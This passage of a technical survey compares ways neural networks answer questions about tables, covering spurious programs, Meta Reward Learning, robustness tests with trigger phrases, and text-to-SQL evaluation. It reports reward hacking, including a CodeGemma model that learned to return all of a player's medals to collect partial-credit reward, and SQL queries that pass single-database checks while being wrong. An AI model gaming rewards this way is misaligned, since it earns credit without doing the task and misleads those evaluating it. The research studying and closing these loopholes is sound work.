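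The filter takes extra human work, because someone has to answer each question on five more tables. In *Adversarial TableQA*, Cho, Amplayo and colleagues (2018) suggest a different label: people mark the cells that the answer depends on. For Q3 they would mark the Silver column, which rules out programs that use Gold or Rank. Like writing an answer, marking cells takes no knowledge of SQL.

### Learning which right answers to trust

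Agarwal and colleagues tried to do without extra labels. Their method, Meta Reward Learning, adds an auxiliary reward that ranks the programs with the right answer against one another:

auxiliary reward = R(z) × (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

R(z) is the usual reward of 1 or 0, so a program with the wrong answer still gets 0. Each f is a feature of the whole program, such as its length or how many of its names match the question. The weights w control how much each feature counts, and training sets them in a loop.

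1. The network takes one training step using the auxiliary reward with the current weights.
2. The updated network tries held-out validation questions, scored with the ordinary reward.
3. Gradient descent works backwards through the training step and changes the weights w so that the same step would have helped more on the validation questions.

The validation questions are also labeled only with answers, not programs, so a spurious program can get them right too. But a preference for correct programs should keep working on other questions, while one that worked by luck on the training tables probably won't.

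| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9% | 72.4% |
| MAPO with a larger starting store | 43.3% | 74.2% |
| Meta Reward Learning | 44.1% | 74.8% |

These test scores are averaged over five runs. They improve on MAPO, the 2018 method with a buffer of successful programs, by 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions and 2.4 on WikiSQL. Part of each gain comes from filling the buffer before training with more varied programs, which iterative maximum likelihood was good at finding. The auxiliary reward itself adds 0.8 points on WikiTableQuestions, or about 35 questions, and 0.6 on WikiSQL. Using the same features only to rerank a trained network's programs lowered accuracy by 3 points, so the benefit depends on having the reward during training.

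The learned weights favored shorter programs with more matches to the question. For Q3 the matches should help, since only the correct program uses a column the question names. The preference for short programs is somewhat at odds with Guu and colleagues' finding that short programs tend to be spurious. This may be because long table programs often contain useless steps, whereas a SCONE program needs some length to describe the right person.

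Agarwal and colleagues also ran a cleaner test in small mazes, where a network reads directions to a goal in one corner and earns a reward for reaching it by any route. They stored the correct route for every training maze, so the search could not fail. In one version, they also stored routes that reached the goal but ignored the directions. Every network solved nearly all of its training mazes. On new mazes, the network trained only on correct routes succeeded 92.6% of the time, and the one trained on the mixture succeeded 69.8% of the time. The spurious routes alone therefore lowered the success rate by 23 points. The auxiliary reward raised it to 74.5%, recovering about a fifth of the loss.

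Agarwal and colleagues connect the problem to reward hacking, the AI safety term for earning a reward without doing what the designers wanted. They warn that rewards like these could lead to harmful behavior once a system is in use. The connection is reasonable, since the program that reads the first row gets the full reward without doing the computation the question requires.

Language models have produced similar cases. *Reinforcing Code Generation* trained CodeGemma, an open model for programming, with partial credit for partly correct results. One question asked for the city where a badminton player had won the most medals. The model learned to return all of the player's medals, with every city and tournament. It reused this query for other athletes, changing only the name, and received 101 points each time. Unlike a spurious program, this query gives the wrong answer even on the original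 database, but the reward was loose enough to give it points.

### Testing a trained Neural Programmer

For the question "Which nation earned the most gold medals?", Neural Programmer wrote the program `reset, previous, first, print Nation`, which returns the right nation without using the Gold column. In the later of their two 2018 studies, Mudrakarta and colleagues examined how often the model succeeded this way and which words caused it.

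They used a method called integrated gradients to trace the influence of each word. It starts from an empty question and moves the word vectors in small steps towards those of the real question. At each step it measures how much each word changes the probability of, say, the first operation, and it sums the changes. The totals for all the inputs add up to the difference in that probability between the empty question and the real one.

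In the gold medal question, the word "gold" pushed the network towards *first*, while "most", which calls for a superlative, pushed it away. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the *next* operation, and removing the word made the answer wrong. The network kept more than half of its accuracy when given only five tokens: "many", "number", "after", "total" and the marker for a table match.

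Mudrakarta and colleagues then changed the questions and tables without retraining the network.

| Test on the development questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33.5% |
| Common words such as "at" and "the" removed | 28.5% |
| Harmless phrases added ("please answer", "do you know") | 27.1% |
| Altered tables | 23% |
| Four phrases built from trigger words added | 3.3% |

The network's accuracy fell by 10.5 points on Pasupat and Liang's altered tables, so nearly a third of its success depended on something about the original tables. The true share could be larger, because columns that start out sorted stay sorted and a program that picks the first row can still give the right answer. It could also be smaller, because crowd workers gave some wrong answers for the altered tables.

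The four phrases are "in not a lot of words", "in not many words", "if its all the same" and "one way or another". None of them changes what a question means, but they contain words that the network had tied to operations. "Not", for example, triggers *next*, *last* and argmin. The 3.3% counts a question as right only if the network answers it correctly with every phrase, placed before or after the question. The harmless phrases in the table show how much of the drop comes from the strictness of this test. They lowered accuracy by 6 points, while the trigger phrases lowered it by 30. Adding only "in not a lot of words" to the end of the question cut accuracy to 10%.

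The network also had default programs that didn't depend on the question. When Mudrakarta and colleagues gave it a table and an empty question, it still wrote a program, and which one depended largely on the kind of table. For medal tables, it tended to write reset, previous, argmax, print. On average, 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions were the same as those it chose for an empty one.

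They take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on the table, but the figure is hard to interpret. Many of the matches are probably resets, which fill the spare steps in most programs. For example, the program "reset, reset, select, count" matches the default "reset, reset, argmax, print" on two of four steps, even though the question determined both steps that matter. The tests with altered tables and added phrases are better evidence, because they measure whether the answer changes.

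### What a visible program shows

The interpreter runs exactly the program that the network wrote, so the program reliably shows how the system got its answer. A reader can see that "previous, first, print Nation" ignores the golds and will fail if someone sorts the table by name. Mudrakarta and colleagues found this error by reading one line. If the network had output "USA" directly, they would have had to infer the error by testing it on many altered tables.

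The program doesn't show why the network chose those steps. Suppose the network answers Q3 with reset, reset, argmax on Silver, print Nation. Every step is right, and the program would still give the right answer if the medal counts changed. But the default program for medal tables already contains argmax, so the network may have used only the word "silver" from the question. It might write the same program if asked which nation won the fewest silvers. So a correct program is good evidence that the answer is right, but weaker evidence that the network understood the wording.

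Testing whether a system understands a question requires changing the question as well as the table. If a system understands Q3, its program should switch to argmin when the question asks for "fewest", switch columns when it asks about "gold", and stay the same when "please answer" is added. Program accuracy, the share of questions with every step right, doesn't test this because it is measured on only one version of each question.

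Longer programs are also harder to check. Four operations on one table are easy to follow, but an expert can miss the same kind of mistake in their own SQL query when it joins several tables.

### Wrong SQL that passes the test

Language models that write SQL are usually trained and evaluated by running the model's query and a reference query on one database and comparing the results. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) gives an example in which a question asks for the number of customers, but the model's query counts orders. In the training database each buyer placed one order, so both counts are 10 and the query earns full reward. In an altered copy with two more customers, who placed five orders between them, the right answer is 12 but the query returns 15. The same weakness appeared in two public training rewards and in eight published systems for the Spider benchmark.

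Comparing the text of the queries would avoid lucky matches, but it would also reject many correct queries. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out that two queries that differ only in the order of their conditions fail such a test, though they always return the same result. Many programs could be wrongly rejected this way, since the group containing the correct program in Pasupat and Liang's work held about 3,000 equivalent programs on average. Graph-Reward-SQL, a reward described in *Reward Blindness* (2026), is a compromise that compares the structure of the two queries as graphs.

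*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) still compares query results, but it looks for a database on which the two queries return different results. It describes this database, with at most five rows per table, as a set of constraints and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying them. For a query with "more than 1,500" and one with "at least 1,500", the solver would only need a row containing exactly 1,500. It usually finds such a database in under four seconds.

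Klopfenstein and colleagues ran this check on ten systems and 1,533 questions from BIRD. The top system's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, because 207 of its queries returned the same result as the reference query on BIRD's database but a different result on another database. It also dropped to fourth place. All ten systems lost between 11 and 14 points. On 135 questions from the harder Spider 2.0, GPT-5's score fell from 42.2% to 36.3%.

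Most of those 207 queries were probably not mistakes. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the top system's mismatches by hand, and the model's query was wrong in only 26%. In 10% the question was ambiguous. For example, a question about male patients tested for a disease could mean the number of patients or the number of examinations. In most of the rest, the reference query was wrong. If the sample is typical, around 54 queries, or 3.5% of the benchmark, returned the right answer by luck.

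In a study of Spider, *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar figure by a different method. They compare the single database supplied with each set of tables against a test suite, a collection of databases on which a query must match the reference every time. Zhong and colleagues had already designed such suites for Spider, and its leaderboard adopted them as its official measure. Liu and colleagues' version has 651 extra databases for 19 sets of tables.

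Liu and colleagues tested how often checking against a single database misses a wrong query. They made small edits to the reference queries, such as dropping a condition or flipping a comparison, and kept the 832 edits that changed the result on at least one database in the suite. On the original database, 7% of these edits left the result unchanged.

They then tested four language models on 508 questions, three times each. Depending on the model, the answers to between 3.4% and 11.0% of the questions passed on one database but failed on the suite. An AI reviewer labelled 26.1% of those answers as real errors, which is about 2% of all answers. It attributed the rest to vague questions, faulty reference queries or artificial databases containing data that no real database would contain.

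Wrong queries that happen to return the right result probably account for 2 to 4 percentage points of a text-to-SQL score, which is small compared with what Neural Programmer lost on altered tables. But the systems are very different, and the SQL benchmarks use larger databases, where such accidental matches are less common.

Wrong reference queries are a bigger problem, and a test suite can't catch them. Liu and colleagues had two SQL experts judge 1,028 answers from two of the models without seeing the reference queries. Of the answers the suite accepted, the experts judged 17.7% wrong for one model and 15.1% for the other. Of the answers it rejected, they judged only 36.8% and 36.3% wrong. The suite probably accepted wrong answers because the model's query and the reference query contained the same mistake, so their results matched on every database.

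One of the faulty reference queries is a spurious program written by a person. The question asks for the weight of the youngest dog, but the query finds the youngest pet of any kind. It still returns the right answer on the original database, just as the nation with the most golds in the medal table also has the most silvers.

Reference queries do make it much easier to get answers for altered tables than it was in 2016, when Pasupat and Liang had to pay people for the answer on every one. Running a reference query gives the answer on any number of copies. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* rewards a model only when its query also matches the reference on copies the model hasn't seen. Training this way removes the lucky matches, but it requires a reference query for each question. It also makes the model copy the reference more exactly, so on the question about the dog, the model learns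 to look for the youngest pet.

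## How did running programs compare with purely neural answering before large language models?

A visible program makes mistakes easier to find, but a system that runs programs doesn't necessarily get more answers right. Between 2015 and 2021, researchers compared such systems several times with end-to-end neural answering. The systems nearly always differed in other ways too, such as how much training data they had, so the scores alone don't show which approach is more accurate.

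### Sums and counts of a few numbers

By 2015, researchers knew that recurrent networks struggled to learn even how to add two binary numbers. Neelakantan and colleagues therefore compared Neural Programmer with a sequence-to-sequence LSTM, an encoder-decoder that reads the question and the table as one string of tokens and writes the answer. They tested the LSTM with and without attention, and with the table before or after the question.

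The task was also easier than the other one-column tests. Every answer was a computed number, and the columns had only 4 to 7 entries, all between −10 and 10. The LSTM got fresh examples at every training step, while Neural Programmer had 50,000 in total.

The best LSTM reached nearly 80% accuracy. When Neelakantan and colleagues tested it on numbers from −50 to 50 without retraining, its accuracy fell to 30%, while Neural Programmer got 100%.

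The LSTM had to learn arithmetic from examples, and the harder test mostly used numbers outside the range of those examples. If the entries are spread evenly over their range, about 95% of the sums it trained on lie between −27 and 27, while nearly 70% of the sums in the harder test lie outside that range. Four in five of the entries in that test are also larger in absolute value than any in training.

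Neural Programmer doesn't have to learn how to add. In these tests, it chooses operations based on the question and the column name, never on the values in the cells. It picks sum whether the column holds 3, 7 and −2 or 30, 70 and −20, and ordinary arithmetic computes the total.

This holds only with hard selection, because the error from blending operations grows with both the size of the numbers and the number of rows. If a column of five numbers adds up to 40, a blend of 98% sum and 2% count gives 39.3, which is 0.7 too low. If every number were five times larger, the blend would be 3.9 too low.

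The LSTM had more data and an easier task than usual, so it probably failed because it could not compute exact answers. But the test also favored Neural Programmer, which had the operations used to generate the questions built in. The LSTM's 80% shows how hard those operations are to learn, but it is little evidence of which system would handle real language better.

### Two neural networks on Wikipedia tables

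In 2016 Neelakantan and colleagues tried two networks of this kind on WikiTableQuestions. One was again a sequence-to-sequence network, and the other was a pointer network, which answers by picking an item from its input instead of writing one. Their pointer network used one attention mechanism to pick a column and another to pick a cell in it, and it made several passes over the table before answering.

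Neither network could handle the whole dataset, so each had its own filtered version.

| Network | Questions kept | Training | Development | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | question and table under 400 tokens together | 8,857 | 1,623 | 8.9% |
| Pointer network | answer is in the table, and the table has under 100 rows | 7,534 | 1,829 | 4.0% |
| Neural Programmer | all in development, tables under 100 rows in training | up to 11,321 | 2,831 | 34.1% |

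The scores aren't strictly comparable, but the filters probably helped the two baselines by removing long tables and, for the pointer network, every question that needed a computed answer. Both still did worse than the simple 2015 system that picked a likely cell and got 13.4% on the full development set. The pointer network's score was close to chance. In the smallest tables, with 8 rows and 5 columns, a random cell is right 2.5% of the time if only one cell is correct.

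Neelakantan and colleagues concluded that discrete operations are hard for neural networks to learn, particularly from small datasets. The pointer network's result suggests that the lack of data was the larger problem. The network did not have to generate numbers, yet it failed on questions whose answers were in the table. With so few examples, it probably hadn't learned to connect questions with columns, whereas Neural Programmer had text matching to help it and only had to choose among predefined operations.

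### Neural Enquirer, an executor made of vectors

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2015) built *Neural Enquirer*, a network that works through a question in steps, as a program would, but has no predefined list of operations. Each of its five layers, called executors, has to learn what to do from questions and answers.

The network first turns every cell into a vector that combines the cell's value with its column name.

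1. It gives each column a weight, based on the question and on the previous executor's summary of the table. Within every row, it adds up the cell vectors using these weights. If all the weight is on Silver, each row's result is the vector of its Silver cell.
2. A small neural network combines that result with the question, the row's previous annotation and the previous summary. Its output is the row's new annotation, a list of 20 numbers.
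3. The executor summarises the table by taking the largest number at each of the 20 positions across all the rows.

The last executor gives each cell a probability of being the answer. All of this is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can train it.

The row annotation works like Neural Programmer's row selector, but with 20 numbers per row instead of one. The extra numbers seem to matter, because the network performed worse when Mou and colleagues tried to make it easier to interpret by adding a gate that marked each row as selected or not. The summary step can help the network handle superlatives by carrying the highest value in a column forward to the next executor.

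Yin and colleagues tested the network on artificial tables about the Olympic Games, with 10 rows and 10 columns. One question, which has the same form as Q2, asks how long the game "with the most medals that has fewer than 3,000 participants" lasted. The trained network's third executor put its weight on the participants column, the fourth on medals and the last on duration. The first two executors' weights made no sense, apparently because the question needs only three steps. The column weights therefore show part of a program, but not what each executor did with its column.

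The hardest questions are nested. For example, answering "Which country hosted the longest game before the game in Athens?" requires first finding the year of the Athens game. Yin and colleagues trained the network on answers alone, and also with labels for the column each executor should use.

| Question type | 25,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 25,000 with column labels | 100,000 with column labels |
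|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a row | 96.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Superlative | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Filter, then superlative | 80.4% | 98.5% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Nested | 60.5% | 64.7% | 92.1% | 99.7% |
| All | 84.0% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 99.9% |

Quadrupling the training data brought accuracy on questions with a filter close to perfect but hardly improved it on nested questions. Column labels improved accuracy on both. Yin and colleagues suspect that the training signal from the answer fades as it passes back through the layers, so the first two executors learn little from it.

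A network with no built-in arithmetic reached 99.9%. This isn't strong evidence against the LSTM result, because the tables contained only 120 different numbers and the network learned a separate vector for each, as it would for a word. It could learn that 2,500 is less than 3,000 as a fact about two familiar words. Every answer was also a table cell, so the network never had to add or count. Yin and colleagues tested it on country and city names it had never seen, and accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 81.3%, but they didn't test it on unseen numbers.

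It was also less reliable with new combinations of columns. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained it on 75,000 simpler questions about tables that each had five of the ten columns. It then correctly answered 77.7% of questions that combined columns from different groups.

### Teaching a program writer with a neural network

Mou and colleagues used the 25,000-example version of this data to compare the neural executor with a network that writes programs using six operations. They trained the program writer in two ways, with REINFORCE alone and with some initial teaching from the neural executor.

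| Question type | Neural executor, answers | REINFORCE alone, answers | REINFORCE alone, programs | Taught first, answers | Taught first, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a row | 96.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Superlative | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter, then superlative | 80.4% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Nested | 60.5% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
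| All | 84.0% | 75.8% | 49.5% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

Trained with REINFORCE alone, the program writer did better than the neural executor on easy questions but much worse on hard ones. On the two harder types, it got about half the answers right without writing a single correct program. It had learned only the last step or two of the programs. Mou and colleagues explain that a wrong filter still leaves the right row among the candidates about half the time. Answer accuracy, which was 75.8%, does not distinguish these spurious programs from correct ones.

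Mou and colleagues first trained the program writer for 40 passes through the data to pick the columns that the neural executor gave the most weight. These columns were correct up to 70% of the time. The program writer had not been trained to choose operations, so almost all of its answers were still wrong. The researchers then trained the program writer with REINFORCE, and its accuracy rose sharply within a few passes.

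Even imperfect teaching makes the search much smaller. If each of four column choices is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right 24% of the time. The network then has to guess only the sequence of operations, out of 6⁴ = 1,296 possibilities. Its chance of writing the correct program is about 1 in 5,400, compared with 1 in 13 million for a random guess. If every question needed four steps and the network had ten tries at each of 25,000 questions, it would find about 46 correct programs in one pass through the data. Random guessing would take about 50 passes to find one.

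The program writer was also faster. These are the times for answering all 10,000 test questions.

| Hardware | Neural executor | Program writer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | 13.86 s | 2.65 s |
| Graphics processor | 1.05 s | 0.44 s |

Running the programs took only 0.002 seconds of the program writer's time, and choosing the steps took the rest. The neural executor must process a vector for every cell, so the speed gap between the two would probably widen on tables with more than 100 cells.

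Mou and colleagues then used the trained program writer to teach a neural executor. They trained the executor on the answers and the columns that the program writer had chosen, and its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 96.5%. Yin and colleagues had reached 96.4% with the true column labels, so the program writer's choices were just as useful. The neural executor was evidently capable of answering most of the hard questions, but its training had lacked information about the intermediate steps.

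These results separate the effects of search and exact execution better than the earlier ones do. The program writer needs the neural network to find its programs, but once it has them, exact execution adds about 3 points (99.8% against 96.5%). That gain assumes a perfect set of operations, though. Mou and colleagues designed their six to cover every question in the data, and no list of operations has done that for WikiTableQuestions.

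### TAPAS: selecting cells without writing a program

By 2020, networks could start from a pretrained language model instead of random weights. One such model, Google's BERT, had learned from a huge amount of text by predicting hidden words. *TAPAS* starts from BERT and continues this training on 6.2 million Wikipedia tables and the text around them, hiding whole cells as well as words. It then trains on questions and answers.

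For each question, the network in *TAPAS* gives every cell a probability of being selected and chooses among count, sum, average and no aggregation. For Q1 ("How many nations won more than 5 silver medals?"), it should select the Silver cells of USA and CHN and choose count. Ordinary code then counts them. *TAPAS* calls this combination of cells and operation a "minimal program", so the method isn't purely neural, although it involves no sequence of steps.

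Searching for the right cells during training would run into spurious selections straight away. The answer to Q1 is 2, and the medal table has 24 ways to select two cells from the same column. *TAPAS* avoids the search with soft selection, which it describes as "similar in spirit" to Neural Programmer's. Write p(c) for the probability of cell c. Then

count = Σ p(c)

sum = Σ p(c) × (value of c)

average = sum ÷ count

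and the predicted answer is the average of these three results, weighted by the probability of each aggregation.

Suppose the Silver cells have the probabilities that Neural Programmer's row selector gave in the earlier example for Q1: 1.0, 0.28, 1.0 and 0.2. The count is 2.48, as before, the sum is 24.92 and the average is 10.05. If the network gives count a probability of 0.9 and sum and average 0.05 each, the predicted answer is 3.98, and gradient descent pushes it towards 2.

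*TAPAS* computes counts and sums with the same formulas that Neural Programmer used in 2015, but over cells instead of rows. It uses the same Huber loss and, like the 2016 version of Neural Programmer, skips examples with very large errors. At test time it keeps only the cells with a probability above 0.5, so the count in the example becomes exactly 2.

The two models differ before this final step. Neural Programmer selects rows by comparing each Silver value with 5 exactly. In *TAPAS*, the network itself has to compute that 11 is more than 5, and only the counting at the end is exact. *TAPAS* also performs only one aggregation, so it can't answer a question that needs two, such as the number of actors with an average rating above 4.

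On the WikiTableQuestions test set, *TAPAS* scored 42.6%, compared with 44.5% for the best program-writing system it lists and a score in the same range for MAPO. Training *TAPAS* first on WikiSQL or on a set of conversational questions raised its score to 48.7% and 48.8%, respectively. *TAPAS* can easily share data between tasks this way because they don't need a common program language. On the conversational questions, it scored 67.2%, against 40.2% for Neural Programmer.

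Removing parts of the network, after a shortened pretraining run, gives an idea of what mattered on the development questions.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 29.0% |
| Without training for aggregation | 23.1% |
| Without pretraining on tables (BERT only) | 17.9% |
| Without information about rows and columns | 17.3% |

Pretraining on tables added about 11 points, nearly twice as much as aggregation. The soft selection also seems to have produced few answers that were right by luck. In a sample of 200 predictions, the model had selected the right cells for 96% of the correct answers that used an aggregation.

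### TaBERT and TAPEX

Pretraining can also help systems that write programs. For *TaBERT*, Yin, Neubig and colleagues (2020) also started from BERT and trained it further on 26 million tables and the English text around them. TaBERT supplies vectors for the words of the question and the columns of the table, and a separate system uses them to write a program.

TaBERT reads only the few rows that share the most words with the question, because reading a whole table would take too much computation. The cell values help it interpret the columns. For instance, a few host cities under Venue make it easier to match that column with the word "city" in Pasupat's example. The interpreter still runs the finished program on every row.

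With TaBERT in place of MAPO's own encoder, the system scored 52.3% on WikiTableQuestions, roughly 9 points more than MAPO had on its own.

In *TAPEX*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network to predict the results of running programs. They generated SQL queries automatically from patterns in the queries that Shi and colleagues' experts had written, and ran them on about 1,500 tables. They then trained BART, a pretrained network that reads one text and writes another, to produce the result from the query and the table. After up to 5 million such examples, they trained it on ordinary questions and answers. The finished system writes its answer directly, without running a program.

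BART alone got 38.0% on the WikiTableQuestions test set, and TAPEX got 57.5%. On the development set, 100,000 synthetic examples raised accuracy from 37.2% to 48.6%, and 5 million raised it to 57.0%. With half a million examples, training on only the easiest queries gave 41.5%, and including harder ones gave 54.2%. Turning the queries into English sentences first didn't help, perhaps because only about 68% of the translations kept the query's meaning.

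TAPEX learned to execute queries, but it still makes mistakes that a database wouldn't. On nearly 20,000 new queries about unseen tables, it gave the right result 89.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 90.6% on queries with a filter but 85.1% on those that compare values, such as "Year <= 2000". It was still much more accurate than the recurrent network of 2015 was with unfamiliar numbers, and its queries were far more varied.

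Training TAPEX to compute answers helped it answer questions directly, but when Liu and colleagues tested it on writing SQL for a database to run, it had no significant advantage over BART. They suggest that a model can learn that "total" calls for a sum without being able to add. This fits Liang's distinction between understanding a question and computing its answer.

These are the test scores on WikiTableQuestions.

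| System | Pretrained on | What runs outside the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Programmer, one network | nothing | four-step program | 34.2% |
| Pasupat and Liang's parser | nothing | program | 37.1% |
| BART | text | nothing | 38.0% |
| TAPAS | text and tables | one aggregation | 42.6% |
| TAPAS with extra question data | text and tables | one aggregation | 48.8% |
| MAPO with TaBERT | text and tables | program | 52.3% |
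| TAPEX | text and synthetic SQL results | nothing | 57.5% |

BART, with no program and no knowledge of tables, roughly matched the 2015 parser. The sequence-to-sequence network's 8.9% was therefore due more to starting from random weights on a small dataset than to the lack of a program. BART and TAPEX are the same network, so the 19.5-point difference between them comes from the synthetic SQL training.

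No two systems in the table differ only in whether they run a program. The closest pair is TAPAS and MAPO with TaBERT, which both started from BERT and then trained on millions of tables. MAPO with TaBERT, which writes programs, was ahead by about 10 points, or by 3.5 when TAPAS was also trained on extra question data. But TAPEX beat MAPO with TaBERT by 5 points without running programs. Among these systems, the kind of pretraining made more difference than whether the system ran a program.

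That result applies to tables that fit in the network's input. *TAPAS* can read at most 512 tokens, and TAPEX also has to take in the whole table as text. Liu and colleagues note that cutting rows or columns to make a large table fit would lower accuracy. MAPO with TaBERT doesn't have this problem, because the network reads only a few rows and the interpreter runs the program on the full table. This advantage makes little difference on WikiTableQuestions, where only about 10% of *TAPAS*'s errors came from tables that were too long.

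## Do today's language models answer better by writing programs or by reasoning in text?

A large language model can answer a question about a table by reading the table as text and reasoning in sentences, or by writing a program in SQL or Python for ordinary software to run. On small tables, text reasoning has caught up with programs and has passed them in some tests. Many databases are far too large for a model to read, so it has to write programs to query them. The best systems now score above 80% on the main benchmarks for such databases.

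Text reasoning is a form of end-to-end neural answering, like TAPEX, except that the model writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives the answer.

### Q2 by both routes

Q2 asks which nation with fewer than 10 golds won the most silvers. A model that reasons in text might write that the USA is excluded because it has 10 golds, that the remaining nations, GBR, CHN and RUS, won 4, 11 and 4 silvers, and that the answer is therefore CHN. The network makes every comparison itself as it predicts the next word.

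A model that writes a program might produce this SQL query:

`SELECT Nation FROM medals WHERE Gold < 10 ORDER BY Silver DESC LIMIT 1`

The database keeps the three rows with fewer than 10 golds, sorts them from most silvers to fewest and returns the first nation, CHN. The model needs only the column names and perhaps a few sample rows to write the query, so the same query would work on a table with a million rows.

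If the model writes "Golds" instead of "Gold" in a query, the database returns an error that the column doesn't exist. Many systems send this error back to the model and ask for a corrected query, which is called a run-and-repair loop. *MATA* (Hyeon, Oh and colleagues, 2026) allows up to three rounds of repair and stops early if a new program is nearly the same as the last one and returns the same result. In its tests, extra rounds helped programs a lot but barely improved text reasoning, probably because running a program gives the model new information and rereading its own reasoning doesn't.

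The Neural Symbolic Machine's code assistance stopped its decoder from writing such errors, whereas a repair loop fixes them afterwards and works with any programming language the model knows.

Neither method catches a query that runs but answers a different question. If the question asks for "fewer than 10" golds and the model writes "Gold <= 10", the database returns USA without any error. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to detect such queries without knowing the right answer. One translates the query back into English so that a model can compare "at most 10 golds" with the question's wording. The other runs the query on small invented inputs, as programmers test their code. These methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a strong query-writing system, which can then decline to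 answer.

### Scores on Wikipedia tables

In *SynTQA*, Zhang, Luu and Zhao (2024) compared the best systems that write programs with the best that answer directly, and found them about equally accurate on the WikiTableQuestions test set. T5, a pretrained network that they trained on the queries from Shi and colleagues' experts, wrote SQL and got 64.7%. OmniTab, which outputs the answer directly, got 62.6%.

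By 2026, reasoning in text was ahead of writing programs. Pyo, Seok and Lee (2026), in *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering*, trained models to write short Python programs with a comment before each step. A larger model wrote the training programs. When one of its programs failed, Pyo and colleagues showed the larger model the right answer and asked for a revision, then discarded any program that just copied the answer. The trained model scored 70.9% with 7 billion parameters. Larger versions scored only slightly higher, at 72.1% with 14 billion parameters and 71.2% with 32 billion.

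Pyo and colleagues also ran Table-R1, a model trained to reason about tables in text. It answered about 82% of the 4,344 test questions correctly, compared with about 71% for the Python programs. Both were right on 2,783 questions, only Table-R1 was right on 768, and only the programs were right on 315.

| Which route was right | 2024: SQL and OmniTab | 2026: Python and Table-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% | 64.1% |
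| Program only | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| Text or direct answer only | 12.8% | 17.7% |
| Neither | 22.5% | 11.0% |

The share of questions that both routes miss has halved. But the share that only one route gets right has hardly changed, from 27.7% in 2024 to 25.0% in 2026, so better models have not made the two routes interchangeable. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, while Pyo and colleagues also accepted small differences in wording or format.

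Part of Table-R1's lead comes from its special training, which may not carry over to other tables. *Rethinking Table Pruning in TableQA* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with 7 billion parameters and counted only exact matches as correct. Table-R1 scored 77.5% on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 52.2% for Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size. On TableBench, a set of 886 harder questions about mostly numerical tables, Table-R1 scored 34.3% and Qwen3-8B scored 48.4%.

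The choice of programming language matters too. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) compares SQL with Python on 145 questions about real government data.

| Model | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 30.3% |

The SQL queries had more syntax errors than the Python programs and more often used the wrong column. The result of comparing text reasoning with programs can therefore depend on whether the programs are in SQL or Python.

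All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are better evidence of how the two approaches differ than of what the strongest current models can do.

### Where reasoning in text fails

A language model does arithmetic by predicting digits, so the result may not be exact. For one question about an average, Pyo and colleagues report that reasoning in text gave 918.67 and the program gave 922. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of errors and found that 61% of those from direct answering involved counting, adding, averaging or subtracting.

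Long tables make this worse because the model can make a mistake on each row. Suppose a model decides correctly whether a row belongs in a count 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would judge every row correctly about 90% of the time in a table of 10 rows, but only about 37% of the time in a table of 100.

Wang and colleagues tested several models on WikiTableQuestions and found that accuracy generally fell as tables got longer. The drop was steepest for questions that require arithmetic, totals or counts. The table length at which accuracy began to fall differed between models.

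Wang and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers by hand for each of three table sizes to see what goes wrong at each size. The errors came from systems that read the table, systems that first cut it down and systems that run programs.

| Main cause of the error | Under 4,000 tokens | Longer, but fits in the model's input | Too long for the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the question to the wrong column or value | 44% | 31% | 52% |
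| Calculation | 24% | 28% | n/a |
| Failing to find the relevant cells | 17% | 26% | n/a |
| Cutting down the table or running a program | 7% | 11% | 41% |
| Other | 8% | 4% | 7% |

The last column has no separate figures for calculation or for finding cells because a program does both on tables of that size. Misreading the question or the columns was the most common cause of errors at every size, and running a program doesn't prevent it.

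Guo and colleagues sorted 100 wrong answers from their system, TabTrim, and found that a much larger share were calculation errors. TabTrim uses a trained model to remove irrelevant rows and columns, and then GPT-4o-mini reads what is left and answers in text, without running a program.

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 42% |
| Adding up or counting | 38% |
| Misinterpreting the question | 7% |
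| Wrong rows kept | 5% |
| Wrong columns kept | 2% |
| Faulty logic | 2% |
| Other | 4% |

TabTrim usually kept the right cells, and GPT-4o-mini then calculated wrongly with them. These figures describe the errors that remain after a good model has trimmed the table, so they don't show how often text reasoning fails on a full table. Guo and colleagues don't say which benchmark the 100 answers came from. Many probably came from TableBench, since Wang and colleagues found few questions in WikiTableQuestions that need a sum or a difference. A calculator could have prevented many of these errors on either benchmark.

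### Where programs fail

Programs calculate exactly, but they need clean data. If a footnote mark turns the USA's silver count from 12 into "12*", a database may store the whole Silver column as text and sort it alphabetically, so that "4" comes after "11". The SQL query for Q2 would then return GBR or RUS without an error message. A person or a model reading the table would probably still understand the count as 12.

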